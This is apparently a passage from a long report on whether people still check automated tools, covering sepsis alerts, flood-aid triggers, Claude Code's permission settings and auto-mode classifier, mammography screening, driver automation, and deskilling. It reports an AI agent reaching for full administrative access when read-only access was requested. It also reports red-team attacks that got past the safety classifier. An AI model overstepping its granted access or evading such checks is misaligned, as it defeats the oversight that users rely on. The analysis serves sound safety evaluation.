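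The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US forecasters have used a higher threshold for issuing tornado warnings since 2012, although their skill had not changed. According to Chatwin and colleagues, the share of tornadoes that struck without warning rose from 34% in the preceding four years to 47%. Conversely, a vendor can make an alert fire earlier by lowering its threshold, without improving the model, so a buyer should compare two versions' lead times at the same false-alarm rate.

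### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals have already been through an upgrade of this kind. Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, released a sepsis alert in 2018 that often did badly in outside tests. In one test covering 38,455 hospital stays, cited in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were right. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a median lead time of zero minutes in two emergency departments, so at least half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis itself.

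An alert that comes before sepsis sets in may still be useless if the doctor already suspects sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) therefore compared the timing of the second version's alerts with the first sign that staff were worried, meaning the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. It covered 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, and set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of cases.

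| Health system | Median lead before sepsis | Median lead before staff's first order | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours | 13% |
| Oregon | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 26% |
| Emory | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 20% |

Only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis. The new version was better at every site, but a hospital that bought it for ten hours' notice might get only three hours. In Oregon, about a quarter of the correct alerts gave staff essentially no advance warning. The model also can't give reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

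False alarms remained common. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for the same patient, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

These lead times may also make the model look better than it is. Staff were receiving the alerts, so they may have ordered some of the antibiotics and tests in response. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could be counted as correct because it had prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

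The four health systems changed the model that triggered the alerts but did not change how staff were meant to handle them. This made the switch well suited to testing whether staff responded differently to a better alert, but the study did not compare their responses or test whether patients did better. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version.

There is more evidence about how staff respond to other alerts. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that clinicians evaluated almost 90% of alerts from a system called TREWS, compared with 6% to 45% for most systems. When they confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient was 18.7% less likely to die in hospital than when they took longer. But *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine (2026)* points out that staff may respond faster to patients who are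 more obviously ill, or on shifts with more nurses, and either could affect survival.

Randomised trials avoid this problem. According to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*, a trial of 60,055 patients in five hospitals compared wards where staff saw sepsis alerts with wards where they didn't. Staff who saw the alerts were more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert, and patients on their wards were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. The alert used a simple checklist rather than AI, so a warning doesn't have to be sophisticated to save lives if people respond to it. Critical Care Reviews notes that hospitals should weigh the benefit against harms such as complications from antibiotics.

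AI alerts have also done well in trials. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when an AI alert was used, compared with about 60% when it wasn't. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, an AI tool warned doctors about patients with high-risk heart tracings. Those patients received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of similar patients whose doctors got no warning.

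All these trials compared an alert with no alert. They give hospitals good reason to install one, but they can't show what happens when a six-hour warning replaces a two-hour one. A hospital making that switch could use the measures in *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow (2026)*, which compares deaths, long stays and antibiotic use before and after staff could see an alert, and estimates the harm from overtreatment and from delay. The hospital should also record how long staff take to respond, because staff who know they have six hours may put off checking the alert. Extra notice should still make checking easier, and the US Food and Drug Administration already considers time pressure when deciding which medical software to regulate.

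### AI forecasts and automatic aid

AI forecasts of weather and floods are already in everyday use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its conventional one in February 2025. In 2024, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported that their AI predicted extreme floods on rivers without gauges five days ahead, at least as reliably as a leading global system identified them on the day they occurred. Google publishes the forecasts for more than 80 countries.

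Developers often value such forecasts with the cost-loss rule. *GenCast (2023)*, which introduced an AI weather model, reports "relative economic value", which is the saving from using the forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect one. Both savings are measured against relying on how often the event usually happens. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid (2025)* applies the cost-loss rule to crews who clear ice from power lines. If sending a crew costs $50,000 and avoids a $400,000 loss, the company should send one whenever the chance of icing is above 12.5%, as long as the crew can get there in time.

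*MW-Nowcast (2026)*, which predicts heavy rain up to six hours ahead, scores each imaginary user as if they had chosen the threshold that works best. Its test used four forecasts at a time, so the lowest nonzero probability was 25%, and the shopkeeper would act on the same forecasts whether her threshold was 10% or 20%. The imaginary users also never tire of false alarms, so a high economic value is not evidence that real users will respond well.

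A person usually decides whether a weather model's forecast should lead to a public warning, but some aid schemes deliberately remove that person. Aid agencies agree in advance on a forecast threshold, a plan and a budget, so nobody has to negotiate funding during a flood. In July 2020, the World Food Programme used such a scheme to send about $53 each to more than 23,000 households in Bangladesh before a flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that got no money. They did not test whether people who come to expect such payments prepare less on their own.

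People still check these schemes, but mostly beforehand, when they choose the threshold. Bangladesh's scheme also had a second automatic check. A forecast ten days ahead started the preparations, and the money went out only when a second forecast, five days ahead, confirmed the danger.

The right threshold depends on how much a false trigger wastes. Suppose a $50 payment is worth $90 to a family that is about to be flooded. If it would still be worth $40 to them without a flood, a false trigger wastes only $10, and the agency should pay whenever the chance of a flood is above 20%. If the aid is useless without a flood, as sandbags might be, the agency should wait until the chance is above 56%. In either case, a false trigger may leave the fund empty when the next flood comes.

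A better forecast can disrupt such a scheme even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose an agency releases aid whenever the forecast chance of a flood passes 50%, and its old model gives such a high chance ten days ahead only once a decade. A new model that justifiably gives higher probabilities might pass 50% twice a decade. The agency would reach more flooded families but spend its budget twice as fast. Before switching, it should run the new model on past years and count how often it would have released aid.

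## Deciding whether the tool has moved from advising to acting

An aid agency that lets a forecast release money has made that decision explicitly and written down the threshold. Many other tools start acting alone without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose the invented hospital's rules say that a radiologist must open every scan before signing the tool's reading. After a few months, most radiologists sign clear readings without looking at the scans. Someone then asks the IT department for a button that signs all the clear readings at once, since people are already signing them one click at a time. A year later, a software update signs them automatically unless a radiologist turns the feature off, and new staff assume it has always worked that way.

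Users come to approve the tool's output out of habit, then a setting approves it automatically, and then that setting becomes the default. Each step seems small because the one before it had already removed most of the checking. A radiologist who signs out of habit can still stop at a scan that makes her uneasy, but the automatic setting approves that scan too. Once the setting is the default, it also applies to people who never chose it.

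*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that designers can deliberately choose how far a tool acts alone, even as it becomes more capable. A hospital could buy a better scan reader every year and still require a signature on each report. But it can make that choice deliberately only if someone notices that there is a choice to make.

### From prompts to settings in Claude Code

The AI company Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on one such change. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it prompted users for permission before each action by default, but they could switch the prompts off.

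People gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Part of this rise may come from people eventually changing a default they never liked.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but the interruption rates don't show that they caught as many mistakes as before. Someone who approves every action in advance has little reason to interrupt. Many interruptions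 also had nothing to do with safety, including the 17% that happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much and the 7% that happened because the user already had enough help.

Interruptions are even rarer when counted per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction led to an average of about ten actions. At that rate, a user who interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once every 110 actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the February figures less favourably than Anthropic does. It takes them to show that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

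The agent's longest turns also got longer. The longest one in a thousand lasted under 25 minutes in late September 2025 and over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models can't be the whole explanation, and comparing the weeks before and after each release would have shown little change. Such figures also depend on who is using the tool, and the longest turns later shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled.

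It may have been reasonable for people to intervene less. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

But the work itself also changed between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, for example by deploying or configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in code that someone will test next week usually does less harm than a mistake on a system that customers are using. The average harm per error may therefore have grown even for users who never changed their permission settings.

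By the summer of 2026, many Claude Code users had set the tool to act without asking for approval each time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that half of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

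When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because more than 97% of the commands may have been safe. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were willing to refuse some things. Users see a plan once, in plain language, and may reject it because they want something else. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

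An agent can carry out a reasonable request in a dangerous way. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing records, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. A user could reasonably have approved the plan and then approved the harmful command without checking it.

### Testing people against an automated check

Anthropic's alternative to the prompts is "auto mode", in which a separate automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. To compare it with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester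 approved it.

| Response to the 1,053 dangerous commands | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers blocked it | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check blocked it | 937 | 89% |
| Only the automated check blocked it | 800 | 76% |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither blocked it | 110 | 10.4% |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's blocking rate did not change with session length.

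Keeping the testers' approval as well as the automated check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Approval could add protection only for the 116 commands that got past the automated check, and the testers caught six of those. That is about 5%, well below their overall rate, although six is too few to be sure of the exact figure.

People working on their own projects might be more careful than paid testers, because they know the code and would suffer the damage. They might also be more tired of prompts. To match the automated check, they would have to catch six and a half times the share that the testers caught. An expert who knows a particular database might manage that for commands affecting it, but it seems unlikely that everyone who approves prompts all day could.

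On the testers' figures, the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under the automated check before more of them got through than with human approval. Anthropic reports that business customers who used auto mode completed only about 25% more code changes. The experiment doesn't measure wrongful overrides, in which the check blocks a safe command, but in this setting those mostly cause delays.

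Anthropic's evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have used auto mode for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if Anthropic flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual-approval ones, serious harm would have been more common in auto mode overall.

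Two outside companies attacked the automated check at Anthropic's request. After seeing some of the successful attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, Anthropic strengthened the check, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use. In the other company's test, no attack succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any check, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves.

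Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. Anthropic produced or paid for all the evidence behind this change, which also makes its product more convenient. Even so, the gap in the testers' experiment is too large to dismiss. It suggests that removing a human check can reduce harm if the check was weak and something better replaces it.

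Auto mode added a check for many users. It ignores the broadest standing permissions, so if someone had allowed every command, the classifier now reviews those commands. The same experiment does not support switching the prompts off without replacing them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This will help only if they review more carefully than the testers, who missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

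### Signs that a person no longer decides

An assessor can often tell from a tool's records whether it has moved from advising to acting. The approval rate is the easiest place to start, but it means little without the tool's accuracy for comparison. If a tool is right on 96% of scans and radiologists approve 99% of its readings, they reject one reading in 100 when four are wrong, so at least three-quarters of the mistakes get through. Even if they approve 96%, they may not be catching the mistakes, because the readings they reject may be correct.

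The table gives examples of what an assessor might find at the hospital, and what might explain each one harmlessly.

| What to look at | A sign that the tool now acts alone | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Staff approve more readings than the tool gets right | The tool is more accurate on this hospital's patients than in the vendor's tests |
| Unopened outputs | Nobody opened the scan before signing 70% of reports | Staff view scans in another program with separate records |
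| Standing permissions | A rule signs most readings automatically | The rule covers only readings that don't affect treatment |
| What happens if nobody responds | The report goes out anyway | Another doctor reads the scan before treating the patient |
| Connected software | The booking system acts directly on the reading | A person confirms the booking before it takes effect |

An assessor should also look at the hardest cases separately, because an average across all tasks can hide lower human involvement in them. Among Anthropic's business and developer customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic's classifier tended to overcount human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower.

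Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The testers' results support that view. Anthropic recommends instead that people should be able to monitor the agent and intervene. This suits software unusually well because people can test code before releasing it, but a hospital that sends a patient home on a wrong reading may have no later chance to intervene.

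### A role change tested on patients

Organisations rarely test a change in a tool's role by measuring what happens to the people affected, but a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening did. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI tool marked suspicious areas and scored every mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores, so the scores in effect determined which women got a second human reader.

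*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that followed about 106,000 women, half of them randomly assigned to each screening method. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Screening missed some of these cancers, so the count can reveal omission errors that never appear in a record of who approved what.

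| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) also reports that the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI. The difference amounts to about 11 women and could easily be chance, but the trial does show that the rate was not meaningfully worse. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant. Kohli's *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (2026) describes interim results that showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

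In the mammography experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. But almost a third of the later suggestions in that experiment were wrong, far more than a good tool would give. The Swedish trial measured the combined effect of good and bad suggestions in ordinary screening, and found that the good ones helped more than the bad ones hurt.

The result strongly supports using AI to decide who needs a second reader, but a radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the tool as Transpara version 1.7.0. A later version might be more accurate and still lead the remaining radiologist to look less carefully. If a hospital then removed that radiologist too, it would be giving the AI a role the trial didn't test.

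### Drivers who become monitors

Partly automated cars steer and control their speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over if the car misses a hazard. This person is still called the driver in the manual, although most of the job is now monitoring.

Attention tends to fall as people get used to the system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied ten people who drove a partly automated Volvo for a month. The corrected figures in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) show that, by the end of the month, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* found that people may pay more attention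 than usual when they first use partial automation, but that their attention fell after six weeks' practice, at least on undemanding roads. A test on the first day could therefore give the opposite impression from a test two months later.

A later study came close to testing an upgrade. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 29 people who drove Volvos over three years, during which the cars received two software updates. The first improved lane keeping, and the second also improved the reminders to pay attention. Drivers in the two earlier groups became more distracted during their month with the car. The last group, which had both improvements, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the beginning. But by then the researchers had started recruiting frequent motorway drivers, so they couldn't say whether the updates made any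 difference.

The same report describes 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders to pay attention rose by 26%, while the rate of more serious warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time to avoid the serious warnings, but they were looking away and doing other things more often around each reminder. Counting only the serious warnings would therefore have made them seem more attentive. Similarly, if a hospital requires radiologists to open each scan, they could all open it and close it again without examining it.

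### The 2018 Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation shows that safety depended heavily on a human operator who had stopped watching. Uber's software could brake in ordinary traffic but left emergency braking to the operator. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems interfered with each other. In simulations, the Volvo's system would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements.

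According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. She spent nearly a third of the final trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as one. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, but this operator looked up about one second before the impact.

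Uber had previously put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, it introduced a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Uber had removed a human check because of a tool that did not improve the car's driving. Cameras already filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Over ten months they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, which should have suggested that the remaining check was weak.

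In its report, the NTSB cites research to argue that operators become more complacent as automation improves. The Tempe crash is an imperfect example because the software was still under development and couldn't predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It better illustrates a company relying on human attention after removing the conditions that supported it. Uber later restored the second operator, added a camera that sounds an alert when the driver looks away, and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on.

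### Partly automated and driverless cars today

Similar failures have happened in cars on general sale. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. Investigators found that overreliance played a part in one crash and probably in the other, where the driver was also speeding and impaired by substances. The cars had cameras to check that drivers were watching the road, but a brief glance ahead reset the timer, and the system could register looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen as looking at the road.

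The NTSB report also draws on an IIHS comparison of cars from two manufacturers. Cars with partial automation did not crash less often than similar cars with only safety features such as collision warnings and emergency braking. Those features reduce crashes. They leave the driver in charge and act when she makes a mistake, whereas partial automation takes over the easy driving and leaves her to catch the car's mistakes. The comparison covered models from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better.

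The latest crash reports can't settle that question, partly because much of the federal record is redacted (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). A system can also be on during a crash it didn't cause, and a driver's intervention can make things worse. In another fatal crash, the driver had overridden the software (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). The pseudonymous commentator Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, calculates that crashes involving Tesla's system have grown faster than the miles driven. But city driving, which is harder, rose from 36% to 42% of those miles, so the crash rate could have risen even if the software had improved.

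Driverless cars have a much better record. Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities, had covered 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, which means about three instead of 58. This is the company's own analysis, and police records of human crashes are incomplete. Waymo adjusts for that in the figure for all injuries but not in the one for serious injuries, where missing records would make human drivers look safer than they are. An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), made the same kind of comparison over 56.7 million miles.

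Waymo's figures show that a machine can do well alone if its developer builds and tests it for that. They compare its software with human drivers, so they don't show whether its cars would be safer or less safe with a person supervising them. Partly automated cars have not met the standard for working alone, yet some of their drivers behave as if they had.

If a hospital's records show that nobody checks the tool, the hospital should hold the tool to the same standard. It must decide whether it would accept the tool's full error rate, because its radiologists no longer catch any of the mistakes.

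## Testing whether people keep the skill to catch errors and take over

If a hospital finds that its radiologists have stopped checking the AI scan reader's results, it could tell them to start again. This will work only if they can still recognise a bleed without the tool.

Some radiologists may have lost the skill to catch errors and take over. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a clear case of skill loss that predates current AI tools. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

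Younger radiologists may never have learned the skill, a problem that *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls "never-skilling". Others may still have the skill but no longer use it. For example, a radiologist might be able to find a small bleed by searching the whole scan, but look only where the tool has put a marker. Practice may restore a lost skill, but a trainee who never had it needs teaching. Neither will help someone who can read scans well but no longer tries.

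### What lost skill costs

Lost skill does harm even while the tool is running. If a radiologist's mistakes are independent of the tool's and her own error rate rises from 20% to 30%, the lowest miss rate the two can reach together rises by half. If she was already checking as well as she could, that increase would outweigh any upgrade that removed less than a third of the tool's mistakes.

It also does harm when the tool is unavailable. Suppose an upgrade cuts the share of wrong reports from 15% to 12% when radiologists have the tool, but their error rate without it rises from 20% to 30%. If the tool is unavailable in a share u of cases, the overall error rates, in per cent, are:

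Before: 15(1 − u) + 20u = 15 + 5u

After: 12(1 − u) + 30u = 12 + 18u

The two are equal when u is 3/13, so the upgrade is still better unless the tool is unavailable in more than about 23% of cases. Breakdowns alone would rarely reach that level, because the tool would have to be down for 84 days a year.

But a tool can be unavailable without breaking down. The newer Epic sepsis alert, for example, needs a blood count to give reliable predictions in a patient's first hour. A tool that reads scans might reject blurred images or scans of patients with metal implants.

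Such cases are often harder for people too. The table splits the same example into ordinary and hard cases, with invented figures that give the same averages.

| Error rate | Ordinary cases (80%) | Hard cases (20%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the old tool | 12.5% | 25% | 15% |
| With the new tool | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Without a tool, before the upgrade | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| Without a tool, after the upgrade | 20% | 70% | 30% |

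If the tool is unavailable only in hard cases, the overall error rate is 15 + 15u before the upgrade and 12 + 50u after it. The upgrade now raises the overall error rate if the tool is unavailable in more than about 9% of all cases. If a mistake in a hard case also does three times as much harm as one in an ordinary case, the limit falls to about 5%.

The calculation assumes the upgrade caused the whole loss of skill. If radiologists would have lost some skill with the old tool, the upgrade caused only the extra loss.

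### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began in late 2021 to use an AI tool that highlights possible growths. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

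The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. Without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%. Across all the later colonoscopies, with and without AI, it was about 24%, which was still lower than before the tool arrived.

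Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, objected that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for patients on the waiting list. The doctors may therefore have been no busier than before, but the researchers accept that the change could have affected the results.

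The patients in the later group were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not fully adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy, which they didn't know for more than a third of the patients. The detection rate fell most at the centre where it had started highest, and may simply have returned to a more normal level there.

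The fall may also matter less than it seems. After the tool arrived, doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, and cancer in eight patients compared with six. These numbers are too small to rule out a harmful change, but they don't show that doctors had begun to miss the most dangerous growths.

The doctors probably kept the skill but used it less, although the paper calls the effect deskilling. They had an average of 27 years' experience, and three months seems too short for them to forget how to find an adenoma. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused without AI, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using a similar tool.

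van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose a more favourable interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". Doctors who leave part of the searching to a reliable tool may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. This becomes unsafe, they argue, if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the tool fails. The Polish researchers replied to this and other letters that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that only well-designed trials could confirm the effect.

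### What happened after doctors gave the tool up

A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across, so the Norwegian and Polish rates aren't directly comparable.

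| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but their apparent improvement afterwards almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence of how much skill they retained.

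Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. On this view, the effect is real but fades once people no longer expect the tool's help. A hospital preparing for breakdowns should then pay more attention to the Polish result, because a radiologist whose tool fails was using it until recently and expects it back soon.

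A longer study in Japan, which followed 53 doctors for three years, found no decline in skill even while they were still using AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving without AI, and the others did not change significantly. Over three years, the doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill.

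The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that, in the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. It suggests that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese study matched similar patients instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a hospital that tested only how often its doctors found any adenoma could miss that they were getting worse at finding cancer.

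*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. This seems right for colonoscopy, where the one study that found a decline has serious weaknesses and the two that found no decline could have missed one.

### Learning with AI from the start

People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill to check the AI's work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment for Anthropic with 52 software developers. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a Python library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code correctly. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

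Developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second.

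How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The four who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven others, who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors, averaged 65%, almost as high as the developers without AI. They took only about two and a half minutes longer than the first four. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more motivated developers may just have asked better questions.

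The experiment measured what people learned in about half an hour and did not test whether they caught up later. It also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answers questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents that write code on their own, because users won't have to think about what to ask.

Learning with AI may also help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who first learned colonoscopy with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently. The study included only six doctors, so it is weak evidence that such training is safe, but it is a reason not to assume that every trainee who uses AI will become less skilled.

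### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

People in aviation have worried about lost skill for much longer, and researchers there distinguish handling an aircraft from working out where it is and what to do next. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

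Manual flying skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. But long-haul pilots also make fewer flights, so automation may not be the only reason they were out of practice.

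The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows how a tool can fail when the work is hardest. Ice crystals blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic at night. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

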